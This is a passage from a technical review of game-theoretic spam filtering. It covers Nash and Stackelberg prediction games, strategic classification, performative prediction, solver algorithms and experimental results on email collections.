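When ρ_G is small, the data generator is penalized only lightly for rewriting emails, so future emails may look very different from the training emails. The defender then needs a stronger penalty on its weights, ρ_D, to be sure of a single equilibrium. If ρ_G is 8, a ρ_D of 0.125 is enough, but if ρ_G is 0.5, ρ_D must be at least 2. Brückner and colleagues find this plausible, because a filter that fits the training emails closely will do badly if later emails are very different.

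Unequal weights can make the condition stricter or looser, because the product of the parameters must then be at least *n* times the sum of a_i · b_i. This minimum is close to *n* (400 for a training set of 400 emails) if both players care almost exclusively about the same email, and can be well below 1 if they care about different emails.

The defender has to estimate ρ_G, which describes how much senders lose by rewriting their messages. The defender chooses ρ_D, and can always satisfy the condition by making it large enough. But a large ρ_D pushes all the weights towards zero, so the game's single solution may be a poor spam filter.

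### The Nash support vector machine

In Nash logistic regression, every training email influences the filter at least slightly, because the slope of the logistic loss is never zero. In an ordinary support vector machine, correctly classified emails outside the margin have no effect on the weights. The theorem does not apply to the support vector machine's loss, because that loss has a kink where it reaches zero and therefore has no second derivative there.

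Brückner and colleagues replace it with a trigonometric loss. Let *m* = *y·z*, which is positive when the filter classifies the email correctly, and choose a width *s* for the smooth part. The loss is

- −m if m is below −s;
- (s − m)/2 − (s/π) · cos(πm/2s) if m is between −s and s;
- 0 if m is above s.

The loss is a straight line for clear mistakes and zero for clear successes, with a piece of a cosine curve joining the two. Its second derivative is continuous, and its curvature at a given score is the same for both labels. The resulting classifier, the Nash support vector machine, therefore satisfies almost the same condition as Nash logistic regression. With equal weights, ρ_D must be strictly greater than 1/ρ_G, because τ can reach 1 here but stays just below 1 for the logistic loss.

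### How to find the equilibrium

Even when there is only one equilibrium, the players may not reach it by taking turns choosing their best responses. Suppose one player chooses *w* to minimize w²/4 + w·x, while the other chooses *x* to minimize x²/4 − w·x. The only equilibrium is at w = x = 0, and the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite. But if *w* starts at 1, the best response is x = 2, the best response to that is w = −4, and the next is x = −8. A defender who refits after each simulated attack could likewise move further from the solution each round.

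The first of the two solvers in the paper uses a line search. It relies on the Nikaido–Isoda function, which adds up what each player would save by switching alone from its current action to a given alternative. If every player considers its best alternative, the sum of these savings is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The solver looks for the point where nobody has anything left to save:

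1. Start with some weights and the unaltered training emails.
2. Work out each player's best response to the current actions.
3. Move both players part of the way towards their best responses. If the total possible saving does not fall by enough, try a step one fifth as long, and keep shortening it until it does.
4. Repeat until the actions hardly change.

Under the theorem's conditions, a short enough step in this direction always reduces the total possible saving. The shorter steps prevent the overshooting seen in the example above, but the solver has to recompute best responses for every step length it tries.

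The second solver, extragradient descent, uses only slopes. Each player could simply take a small step that lowers its own cost, but when interests conflict, such steps can carry the pair around the equilibrium instead of towards it. The solver therefore looks ahead before it moves:

1. Compute the slopes of all the costs at the current actions.
2. Take a trial step downhill for every player, and move any action that leaves the allowed set back to the nearest allowed one. Shorten the step if the slopes change too much along the way.
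3. Compute the slopes again at the trial point.
4. Return to the starting point and take the actual step, using the slopes from the trial point.
5. Repeat until the actions hardly change.

Each round of the solver takes little computation, but the solver often needs several thousand rounds, while the line search usually needs only a few. Brückner and colleagues could not establish which is faster overall. The line search took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary classifier.

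The size of the problem also matters, because the data generator chooses a new version of every training email. The email collections that Brückner and colleagues test have between about 215,000 and 582,000 distinct features. To reduce the problem, they assume that each rewritten email is a combination of the training emails. With 400 training emails, each rewritten email then has 400 coordinates, so the data generator chooses 160,000 numbers in total. A sender who wanted to carry out this plan would still have to find an actual message with the right coordinates, and typically more than one would fit.

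### What happens when the condition fails

The condition on the regularisation parameters is sufficient but not necessary, so a game that violates it may still have a single equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues tested how far they could violate it without losing uniqueness. They drew 400 emails from an email provider's collection and ran extragradient descent from a random starting point. Then they ran the line search on the same emails from a different random starting point and measured the distance between the two sets of weights. They did this ten times for each setting, with ρ_G equal to 1, 4, 16 and 64, and ρ_D ranging from twice the required minimum to far below it.

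When the condition held, the two solvers always found the same weights, within numerical accuracy. They also agreed in every run when ρ_D was half or a quarter of the required minimum. At still smaller values, some runs did not converge, and others converged to different equilibria.

The sources are inconsistent about how small ρ_D must be before the trouble begins. According to the paper's text, it appeared when ρ_D was too small by a factor of 8 or 16. The graph's legend gives the two lowest settings as 2⁻⁴ and 2⁻⁶ times the minimum, which are factors of 16 and 64. The 2011 preprint and Brückner's dissertation contain the same discrepancy. The legend is probably right, since it lists the individual settings. If so, the test does not show what happens between factors of 4 and 16.

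Ten agreeing runs do not prove that there is only one equilibrium, and Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that a second may exist but be hard to find. A run that fails to converge does not prove that there are several, because the solvers are no longer guaranteed to converge when the condition fails. Only the runs that moved toward different equilibria suggest that there is more than one.

There is some reason to expect the simple rule to be about four times stricter than necessary. It treats τ as 1, but τ gets close to 1 only for legitimate emails with extremely high spam scores. If every legitimate email scores 0 or less, τ is at most ½, and the required product of the two parameters falls to ¼ of what it is under the rule. The exact limit is also ¼ in the invented game with one email, which has three equilibria if the product is below ¼ and one otherwise. This doesn't extend the theorem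 to real email, because the proof has to cover all possible filters, including those that give legitimate mail high scores.

Brückner and colleagues did not always meet the condition. When they studied how the amount of rewriting depends on ρ_G, they fixed ρ_D at 1/n, which is 1/400 for their training sets, and varied ρ_G from about 1 to 100. With equal weights, all these settings violate the condition by factors of 4 to 400. The equilibria they report for the smaller values of ρ_G may therefore not be the only ones.

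### Why the threshold example has no such equilibrium

The spam filter with a single threshold has no equilibrium unless the defender randomises. This is consistent with the theorem because the example violates its assumptions. The defender's loss counts errors, and Brückner and colleagues note that this loss is neither convex nor smooth. It jumps whenever the threshold crosses a score at which spammers have bunched their mail.

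The spammers' behaviour jumps as well. With the threshold at 10, spammers lower the score of spam just under 12 to the threshold but leave spam just over 12 unchanged. When best responses jump like this, there may be no pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so the argument that an equilibrium exists fails.

Replacing the error count with a logistic loss would remove the jumps, but it would also change the spammer's goal. A real spammer gains nothing from lowering a score from 14 to 13 if the filter still blocks the email, yet the logistic loss rewards that reduction almost in full. In the best-response formula, *p_i* is close to 1 for spam far above the threshold and only ½ for an email right at it, so the spam least likely to get through is rewritten the most. Dalvi and colleagues' attacker instead left a message alone when disguising it wasn't worthwhile. In Nash logistic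 regression, smaller filter weights make rewriting less worthwhile, but the spammer still rewrites spam if any weight is nonzero.

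## What changes when the attacker sees the classifier first?

A spammer can open an account with an email provider, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. After enough tests, the spammer knows roughly how the filter scores an email, so the simultaneous-move game no longer describes the situation. In their 2011 paper, Brückner and Scheffer therefore let the defender move first, in what they call the Stackelberg prediction game. The defender commits to a weight vector, anticipating that the data generator will see it and rewrite the emails in response.

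The defender no longer needs to keep the filter secret or assume that the simultaneous-move game has only one equilibrium. But the defender still has to know the attacker's cost function and trust the attacker to minimise it.

### A problem inside a problem

The cost functions C_D and C_G are the same as in the simultaneous-move game, and only the order of moves changes. If X′ stands for all the rewritten emails together, the defender now has to

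minimise C_D(w, X′) over w, where X′ minimises C_G(w, X′) for that w.

This is a bilevel problem because the defender has to solve the data generator's problem before computing the loss for even a single weight vector. If the data generator has several equally good responses, the defender assumes the one that is worst for the filter.

Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all costs and constraints are linear, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. According to Brückner and Scheffer, the general-purpose methods work only for small problems and may not reach a local optimum. Much of the difficulty comes from limits on what the data generator may write. As the classifier's weights change, the generator's best response can reach one of these limits, which creates a kink in the defender's cost.

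Brückner and Scheffer let the data generator move an email to any point in the feature space. This allows senders to make changes that are impossible in real text, just as the convex action sets do in the simultaneous-move game.

### Every email moves along the weight vector

Without limits, the inner problem has a simple solution. Suppose the data generator's loss ℓ_G is convex and has a continuous slope. For fixed weights, email *i* contributes

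b_i · ℓ_G(w·x_i′) + (ρ_G/2n) · ‖x_i′ − x_i‖²

to the data generator's cost. The squared distance curves upwards in every direction, so there is exactly one minimum, at the point where the slope is zero:

b_i · ℓ_G′(w·x_i′) · w + (ρ_G/n) · (x_i′ − x_i) = 0.

Solving for the new email gives

x_i′ = x_i + τ_i · w, with τ_i = −(n·b_i/ρ_G) · ℓ_G′(w·x_i′).

The filter uses only the score w·x, and a change at right angles to the weight vector *w* alters the email without affecting that score. Senders want to alter their emails as little as possible, so they move every email straight along *w*, which is the smallest change that reaches a given score.

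The new score is w·x_i + τ_i·‖w‖², so a single number τ_i describes the whole response to the filter, however many features the email has. The defender's problem now has only one level:

minimise the sum of a_i · ℓ_D(w·x_i + τ_i·‖w‖², y_i) + (ρ_D/2) · ‖w‖²

over *w* and all the τ_i, subject to one equation per email,

τ_i = −(n·b_i/ρ_G) · ℓ_G′(w·x_i + τ_i·‖w‖²).

With 400 training emails, 400 numbers describe the data generator's response, while the solvers for the simultaneous-move game handle 160,000. The tie-breaking rule also no longer matters, because the data generator has only one best response.

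The new problem is generally not convex. Brückner and Scheffer solve it by sequential quadratic programming, which replaces it with a series of simpler quadratic problems. This method finds a point that meets the conditions for a local optimum, but a better point may exist elsewhere.

### Three versions of the data generator

Brückner and Scheffer study three choices for the data generator's loss. In the worst-case version, it is the negative of the defender's loss. The derivation above then fails, because the negative of a convex function is not convex (unless the function is linear). They go back to the bilevel problem, which splits into a separate question for each email: which allowed change would raise the defender's loss the most? If senders can move an email by a distance of up to *r*, the worst change shifts the score of a linear filter by r·‖w‖ towards the wrong side. The loss of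 a support vector machine then becomes

max(0, 1 − y·(w·x) + r·‖w‖).

This is a special case of the method by which Teo and colleagues train a classifier against a set of changes.

In the linear version, the data generator's loss is the score itself. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so no equations remain to be solved. With equal weights, b_i is 1/n and τ_i is −1/ρ_G for every email. Each email moves by −w/ρ_G, and its score becomes

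w·x_i − ‖w‖²/ρ_G.

Every score falls by the squared norm of the weights divided by the data generator's regularisation parameter. If the defender doubles all the weights, the original scores double but the drop quadruples.

Let κ be the size of this drop. A support vector machine is trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. To meet these targets after the drop, the original spam must score at least 1 + κ and the original legitimate mail at most −(1 − κ). The result is a support vector machine with uneven margins, 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for legitimate mail, a type of classifier that already existed. As ρ_G grows, κ shrinks to zero and the classifier becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

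The margin for spam is wider because a lower score brings spam closer to being accepted and takes legitimate mail further from being blocked. Brückner and Scheffer find the wider margin plausible because spam varies greatly while legitimate mail hardly changes, but in this version of the model legitimate mail moves exactly as far as spam.

If the defender could also set the blocking threshold, it could undo a shift that is the same for all mail by keeping the weights of the ordinary support vector machine and blocking everything above −κ instead of 0. Each rewritten email would then get the same verdict as its original did with the threshold at 0. In the model the threshold is always 0, so the defender has to change the weights.

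Legitimate mail can also make the linear version hard to solve. For spam, the defender's loss is still a convex function of the weights after the rewriting. For legitimate mail it may not be, because very large weights in any direction push all scores down. If the defender uses the logistic loss, all emails have equal weight, and half are legitimate, then a ρ_D of at least 1/ρ_G makes the defender's overall objective convex, and a local solver finds the best weights. Nash logistic regression needs the same minimum ρ_D to guarantee a unique equilibrium.

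In the logistic version, the data generator has the same loss as in Nash logistic regression. With equal weights, τ_i is therefore −p_i/ρ_G, where *p_i* is again the spam probability of the rewritten email. The only difference from the Nash version is that the defender now foresees this response. When Brückner and Scheffer set ρ_G to 4, the data generator added or deleted an average of about 32 words per spam email and 3 per legitimate email. At 64, the averages fell to about 16 and practically zero.

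### Why the committed classifier does not fit the mail it receives

Let X′(w) be the data generator's best response to the weights *w*. A defender who commits minimises C_D(w, X′(w)), in which *w* appears twice. By the chain rule, the slope of this cost is

∂C_D/∂w + sum of (∂x_i′/∂w)ᵀ · ∂C_D/∂x_i′.

The first term measures how the cost changes with the weights if the emails stay the same. The sum measures how it changes because senders react to the new weights. A Nash defender takes the emails as given and sets only the first term to zero. A defender who commits first sets the whole expression to zero, so the first term is nonzero whenever the sum is. In that case, the committed classifier does not have the lowest cost on the mail it receives, and refitting it to that mail would change it.

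Committing also never gives the defender a higher cost than playing the Nash weights, as long as the attacker sees the filter and responds as the model assumes. This is because the defender chooses the best of all weights, including the Nash weights. If the reaction term is not zero at the Nash weights, some small change to them lowers the defender's cost.

In the linear version with equal weights, the reaction term is −(S/ρ_G)·w, where *S* is the weighted sum of the slopes of the defender's loss at the new scores. The slope of the penalty on large weights is ρ_D·w. Both terms are multiples of *w*, so the committed classifier satisfies the same condition as one fitted to the mail it receives, but with a regularisation parameter of ρ_D − S/ρ_G instead of ρ_D.

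If the loss comes mostly from spam with low scores, *S* is negative and the penalty becomes stronger, because smaller weights give spammers less reason to rewrite their messages. If it comes mostly from legitimate mail with high scores, *S* is positive and the penalty becomes weaker, because larger weights encourage honest senders to lower their scores too. As in Kabra and Patel's regression model, the right penalty depends on how strongly the data change in response to the model.

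### A game with one email

An invented game with a single spam email shows the size of these effects. The email has one feature, which starts at 1, and the defender wants its score to be 1. The defender's cost is

½(w·x′ − 1)² + ¼w²,

and the attacker minimises w·x′ + (x′ − 1)², the score plus the squared change. This is the linear version with ρ_D = ½ and ρ_G = 2, except that the defender uses a squared loss. The attacker's best response is x′ = 1 − w/2, which gives a score of w − w²/2.

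A defender who ignores the attacker fits the original email and chooses w = 0.667. In the Nash equilibrium, w is the best fit to x′, which is itself the attacker's best response to w. This gives w³ − 4w² + 8w − 4 = 0, whose only real solution is w = 0.704, and the attacker moves the feature to 0.648. A defender who commits first minimises ½(w − w²/2 − 1)² + ¼w², which gives w³ − 3w² + 5w − 2 = 0 and w = 0.547.

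The table shows what each weight costs the defender in three situations.

| Defender's weight | Nobody attacks | Attacker sees nothing and sets the feature to 0.648 | Attacker sees the weight and responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.667 (clean fit)** | 0.1667 | 0.2725 | 0.2654 |
| **0.704 (Nash)** | 0.1677 | 0.2718 | 0.2718 |
| **0.547 (commitment)** | 0.1775 | 0.2833 | 0.2564 |

Each weight is the best choice in exactly one column. If the attacker sees the weight, the Nash defender does worse than one who ignores the attacker. The Nash defender expects the feature to shrink to 0.648 and chooses a larger weight to compensate, but this gives the attacker more reason to shrink the feature.

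Refitting has the same effect. A defender who starts at 0.667 and refits after each attack moves to 0.706 and then to 0.704, while the cost rises from 0.265 to 0.272 and stays there.

If the defender commits to a weight of 0.547, the attacker moves the feature only to 0.727. The best fit to that feature is a weight of 0.707, which would lower the cost from 0.256 to 0.243 at first, but raise it to 0.272 once the attacker responded. At the committed weight, the first term of the slope is −0.165 and the reaction term is +0.165, so they cancel. With the regularisation parameter corrected from 0.5 to about 0.80, fitting the feature of 0.727 gives the committed weight of 0.547.

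Committing first lowers the defender's loss by only about 3% compared with ignoring the attacker. It is also the worst of the three choices if the attacker cannot see the weight, so the defender needs to know whether spammers probe the filter.

### When the attacker moves first

Some researchers reverse the order and make the attacker the leader. Brückner and Scheffer name two examples, *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) and *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning* (Liu and Chawla, 2009). In this order, a spammer launches a new campaign, and the provider adjusts its filter after seeing the emails.

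The defender's task becomes easy because the emails are fixed by the time it chooses a classifier, so it only has to minimise its loss on them, as in ordinary training. The attacker now faces the bilevel problem, because it has to anticipate how the defender will retrain. Brückner and Scheffer object that such an attacker reveals how future data will differ before the defender commits to a classifier, which contradicts the intuition behind an adversarial problem. Their objection is convincing for a filter that stays in place for months while spammers test it, but weaker for a provider that retrains every few hours, as in the case Zrnic and colleagues describe.

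Even then, the defender may see the new emails without knowing which are spam. Brückner's dissertation treats this case as learning under covariate shift, where the training and test inputs follow different distributions but the relation between input and label stays the same. That relation can change when spammers disguise their emails. If they copy the wording of legitimate mail, an email with that wording becomes more likely to be spam.

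The one-email game can also be played in this order. The attacker then picks the feature knowing that the defender will choose the best fit to whatever feature it sees.

| Who moves first | Weight | Feature | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | 0.547 | 0.727 | 0.256 | 0.472 |
| **Neither** | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.272 | 0.580 |
| **Attacker** | 0.696 | 0.590 | 0.295 | 0.579 |

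Both sides do best when the defender leads. The defender's smaller weight benefits the attacker by giving the email a lower score, and the attacker also spends less on changing the email. When the attacker leads, it gains almost nothing compared with simultaneous play, but the defender is considerably worse off. Zrnic and colleagues found the opposite in their logistic regression model, where both sides prefer the attackers to lead. The better order for each side therefore depends on the cost functions.

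A leader's choice is usually not a best response to the follower's reply. The attacker who leads with 0.590 would prefer 0.652 after seeing the defender's weight of 0.696. *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* (Liu and Chawla, 2010) calls its model a Stackelberg game but describes the solution as a Nash equilibrium, and those are different outcomes in the one-email game.

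### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have also studied the defender-first game as strategic classification, where the attacker is often a person seeking a loan or a university place. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Moritz Hardt and colleagues call the players Jury and Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant sees it and then changes each person's features, incurring a penalty for the changes. The Jury wants the classifier's output on the changed features to match the true label, which depends on the original features.

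The Contestant's loss in this game is not smooth, because a change helps only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance, as in the spam example with a single threshold. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a test on which everyone who scores at least 50 points is qualified. If nobody could change their score, the Jury would publish a threshold of 50. If people can raise their scores by up to two points, a published threshold of 52 restores perfect accuracy.

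Perfect accuracy is possible here because qualified people adapt as well. Those with scores between 50 and 52 raise them to 52, and people below 50 cannot reach the new threshold. In the spam example, honest senders never change what they write, so the stricter threshold blocks 10% of all mail. The defender therefore loses less accuracy by committing to a classifier first if honest people adapt too, though they then bear the burden of adapting.

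Hardt and colleagues show that with many features and arbitrary costs, it is NP-hard even to approximate the Jury's best result. For a natural class of cost functions, however, they construct a classifier that comes arbitrarily close to that result. The Jury then needs to know only the cost function and can learn the rest from labelled examples.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a local optimum, a classifier that no small change improves, is PLS-hard for a finite population. This means the problem is at least as hard as every other in a large class of local search problems, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. Brückner and Scheffer avoid this difficulty by using smooth losses and a squared-distance cost, so their method can find a local optimum efficiently, but only for a simplified attacker.

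### Stable and optimal predictions

Performative prediction includes strategic classification as a special case. In the one-email game, the Nash weight of 0.704 is performatively stable and the committed weight of 0.547 is performatively optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality cannot be refuted from the data it produces. The committed weight is not stable in this sense, because a weight of 0.707 would perform better on the data it produces.

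The optimal classifier can be less cautious than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1, the predicted probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The prediction is therefore partly self-fulfilling, and ε measures how strongly. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal choice is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

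If μ and ε are both 0.2, a predictor that ignores the effect uses θ = 0.2 and has an average squared error of 0.194. The stable θ is 0.25, with an error of 0.188, and the optimal θ is 0.333, with an error of 0.183. The optimal θ is larger than the stable one because more extreme predictions make the coin more predictable. In the email game the reaction hurts the defender, so a defender who commits first chooses a smaller weight. Refitting improves the predictions of the coin but makes the email filter worse.

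Stable points can be much worse than this. In one example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), refitting converges to the choice with the *highest* loss after the data have reacted. This happens when the strength of the reaction is more than half the limit below which Perdomo and colleagues guarantee convergence.

The same distinction appears when a defender learns over many rounds. Regret measures this learning as the difference between the defender's total loss and that of the best fixed classifier in hindsight. In ordinary regret, the fixed classifier's loss is calculated on the data that actually arrived. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), any algorithm whose average ordinary regret goes to zero converges to performative stability, possibly as a mixture of several models.

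*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) instead uses Stackelberg regret, which measures the fixed classifier's performance on the data people would have sent in response to it. The best classifier by this measure is the one the defender should commit to. An algorithm with low ordinary regret can therefore still end up with a filter like the Nash filter in the email game.

The two approaches also assume different things about how the data react. To show that refitting finds a stable classifier, Perdomo and colleagues need only a limit on how strongly the data react, not a cost function. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that finding an optimal classifier generally requires exploring how the data react to every possible classifier. Brückner and Scheffer's formula for *x_i′* gives these reactions without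 any experiments, but it depends on an assumed cost function. If that function is wrong, the defender optimises against a reaction that will not occur.

### Faster ways to solve the game

Since 2020, researchers have made one special case of the game much faster to solve. Both sides use squared losses. The defender wants email *i* to get its true label *y_i* as its score, while the sender wants it to get some other value *z_i* and minimises

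(w·x_i′ − z_i)² + γ·‖x_i′ − x_i‖².

The email again moves along the weight vector. If α = ‖w‖²/γ, its new score is

(w·x_i + α·z_i)/(1 + α),

a weighted average of the original score and the score that the sender wants. The larger the filter's weights, the closer the result is to the sender's target. The defender therefore has a reason to keep the weights small even without a separate penalty.

The defender's loss is now a fraction with *w* in both the numerator and the denominator, and is not convex. Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed in 2020 how to find the global optimum by bisection. They guess the lowest possible loss, check whether the guess is too high or too low, and halve the remaining interval. Each check requires solving a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem over matrices that is slow to solve when there are many features. A typical run needs about 30 checks.

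Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, proved that solving a single semidefinite programme is enough to solve this game. They then reduced that programme to a second-order cone programme, which is far easier to solve. On artificial data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the semidefinite programme 178 seconds, and the cone programme 0.37 seconds.

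The reported speed-up of more than 20,000 times leaves out a preliminary matrix decomposition that took another 0.41 seconds. Including it reduces the speed-up to nearly 10,000 times. The decomposition matters more as the number of features grows. With 6,000 features it took 10 to 11 seconds, while the cone programme took about 3.

Another test used data on 1,599 red wines and a simulated producer who alters a wine's measurements to get a higher quality rating. The methods that find the global optimum predicted quality more accurately than ordinary regression or the 2011 approach did. This shows that finding the global optimum can be worthwhile, but the simulated producer behaved exactly as the model assumes.

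In 2022, Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed the decomposition by a change of variables. They replace *w* and α with

w̃ = 2w/(√γ·(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

The squares of the new variables add up to 1, so every filter corresponds to a point on a sphere. A filter with zero weights is at one pole, where α̃ is −1. As the weights grow without limit, the filter approaches the other pole, where every email gets the score its sender wants.

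The fraction disappears, because the new score of email *i* is

½z_i + ½α̃·z_i + ½√γ·(w̃·x_i),

which is linear in the new variables. The defender now has an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on the sphere. Mathematicians have long studied such problems and can find the global optimum even though a sphere is not a convex set. For a given accuracy, the computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data. That suits email, since most words in the vocabulary do not occur in any given message.

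A further method comes from Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. It keeps two copies of the solution, one that fits the data and one that lies on the sphere, and brings them together step by step:

1. Fit the first copy to the data, with a penalty for moving away from the second.
2. Move the second copy to the nearest point on the sphere, after correcting for earlier disagreements.
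3. Record how far apart the two copies still are, and use this in the next round.

The first step solves a system of linear equations with the same matrix each time, so the computer needs to factorise that matrix only once.

The new method is faster than the best earlier method on some data and slower on others. Wei and colleagues tested artificial data with 30,000 features and about one in 10,000 entries nonzero. With 15,000 examples, their method took 0.68 seconds, an iterative solver for the 2022 formulation took 1.35 seconds, and the cone programme took 342 seconds. With 90,000 examples, the new method took 8.97 seconds and the iterative solver took 2.78. The iterative solver was also faster on dense data with 10,000 features and 5,000 examples, taking 4.9 seconds compared with 12.5. The new method's speed also depends on the size of the penalty in the first step, and Wei and colleagues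 leave finding a good rule for choosing it to future work.

All these solvers require linear predictors and squared losses. A squared loss is an odd way to model a spammer, because it penalises a score below the target as much as one above it. If a spam email already scores below its sender's target, the sender in the model will alter it to look more like spam. The logistic loss of the 2011 game does not have this flaw, but no comparable method guarantees the global optimum for that version.

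## Do these classifiers filter real spam better?

The game-based filters usually beat ordinary ones on real mail sent after the training period, when both are trained on 400 emails. But the spammers who wrote that mail had never faced any of the tested filters, so the advantage may come from coping with ordinary changes in email rather than from anticipating an attacker.

### How the tests worked

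Brückner and Scheffer and Brückner and colleagues tested their filters on the same four collections, each sorted by date.

| Collection | Emails | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider** | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 | mail from an email service provider |
| **Mailing lists** | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 | public mailing lists, plus spam from a spam trap |
| **Private** | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 | the researchers' own mail and newsletters |
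| **TREC 2007** | 75,496 | April to July 2007 | a public test collection |

Spam makes up between 65% and 77% of the mail, according to Brückner's dissertation. In the mailing-list collection, the spam and the legitimate mail come from different sources, so a filter can score well partly by learning to tell the sources apart.

For each run, the researchers drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest few thousand messages and trained every method on them. They repeated this 20 times, divided the later mail into 20 consecutive periods, and compared the methods in each period with a paired t-test, which checks whether one method consistently beats another across the same 20 draws. Four email collections with 20 periods each give 80 comparisons for every pair of methods.

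The score is the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked emails that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). If a filter catches *C* spams and makes *E* errors of either kind, its F-measure is

2C/(2C + E).

Blocking a legitimate email therefore lowers the score as much as missing a spam email. This is an odd measure for a provider that wants almost no false positives, and neither paper reports false positives separately.

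### Against a simulated spammer

Before testing on later mail, Brückner and colleagues ran a test in which they controlled the attack. The defender trained either an ordinary classifier or a Nash classifier on a sample of 400 emails. The data generator either left a different sample of 400 unchanged or rewrote it according to the Nash equilibrium. The table gives the average F-measure over 100 repetitions. Its last column, calculated from the other four, shows the attack probability above which the Nash classifier has the higher expected score.

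| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, no attack | Nash, attack | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | | | | | |
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 | 72% |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 | 14% |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 | 65% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 | 14% |
| **Support vector machine** | | | | | |
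| Provider | 0.955 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 59% |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.976 | 12% |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.932 | 0.957 | 0.936 | 50% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0% |

The Nash classifier does better under attack in all eight rows, but worse without an attack in seven. On the provider's mail with no attack, ordinary logistic regression has an F-measure of 0.957, or about 9 errors for every 100 spams caught, and the Nash version has 0.924, or about 16 errors. Under attack, ordinary logistic regression makes about 19 errors for every 100 spams caught, while the Nash version still makes about 16.

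To find the break-even point, let *L* be what the Nash classifier loses without an attack and *G* what it gains under attack. If an attack has probability *p*, the Nash classifier is better when p·G is larger than (1 − p)·L, which means

p > L/(L + G).

For logistic regression on the provider's mail, *L* is 0.033 and *G* is 0.013, so the attack must be at least 72% likely. On the mailing lists, *L* is 0.003 and *G* is 0.018, so it only needs to be 14% likely.

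These percentages are rough. They average F-measures, but the F-measure of a mixed stream of mail is not the average of its parts' F-measures. Counting errors per 100 spams caught instead gives almost the same results for these two cases, 71% and 14%. Rounding matters more where the differences are tiny. For logistic regression on TREC 2007, the published figures are compatible with any break-even point from 0% to about 29%. The calculation also assumes that either all spammers adapt or none do, whereas a real provider receives mail from both kinds.

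A larger problem is that the simulated spammer behaves as the defender expects. Both sides use the same cost functions and the same regularisation parameter for the data generator, and only their samples of email differ. The test shows that a defence computed from one sample works against an attack computed from another, but it provides no evidence that real spammers behave as the defender expects.

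The test may also overstate how well the ordinary classifier withstands attack. The simulated spammer uses its equilibrium strategy, which is the best response to the Nash weights. A spammer who had probed the ordinary classifier could tailor the attack to it and would probably do more damage.

### Results on later mail

The next test uses real emails with no simulated changes. For each game-based filter, the table shows how many of the 80 comparisons it did significantly better in, then how many it did significantly worse in. The rest showed no significant difference. The worst-case classifier is the support vector machine of Teo and colleagues.

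| Filter | Source | Against logistic regression | Against support vector machine | Against worst-case classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | Brückner and Scheffer | 72:0 | 72:0 | 40:6 |
| Nash logistic regression | Brückner and colleagues | 59:5 | 57:8 | 57:5 |
| Nash support vector machine | Brückner and colleagues | 71:2 | 65:2 | 57:3 |
| Stackelberg, logistic | Brückner and Scheffer | 57:5 | 69:6 | 30:18 |
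| Stackelberg, logistic | Brückner | 68:5 | 63:5 | 56:1 |
| Stackelberg, linear | Brückner and Scheffer | 48:6 | 54:6 | 23:20 |
| Stackelberg, linear | Brückner | 54:7 | 51:9 | 40:5 |

If two methods were equally good, chance would produce about four significant results in 80 tests, roughly two in each direction. The Nash and Stackelberg filters beat the ordinary classifiers far more often than that. However, the 20 periods of a collection share the same 20 trained models, so the 72 wins are not all independent. The counts also don't measure the size of each win, which the papers show only in graphs.

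The Nash support vector machine uses an unusual smooth loss, but the loss does not explain its success. Brückner and colleagues tested this by training a classifier with the same loss but no attacker. It came last of all the methods, beating the Nash version twice and losing to it 74 times.

The three Stackelberg filters differ mainly in the data generator's goal. The version in which the generator tries to maximise the defender's loss beat the logistic version only 9 times and lost to it 48 times. This supports Brückner and Scheffer's view that a defender who assumes spammers want only to harm it prepares for the wrong changes.

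The tests do not settle whether the defender should plan for simultaneous moves or for an attacker who sees the filter. In the only direct comparison, Nash logistic regression did significantly better than the logistic Stackelberg filter 14 times and significantly worse 16 times. Chance would produce far fewer than 30 significant differences, so each filter does better on some of the mail.

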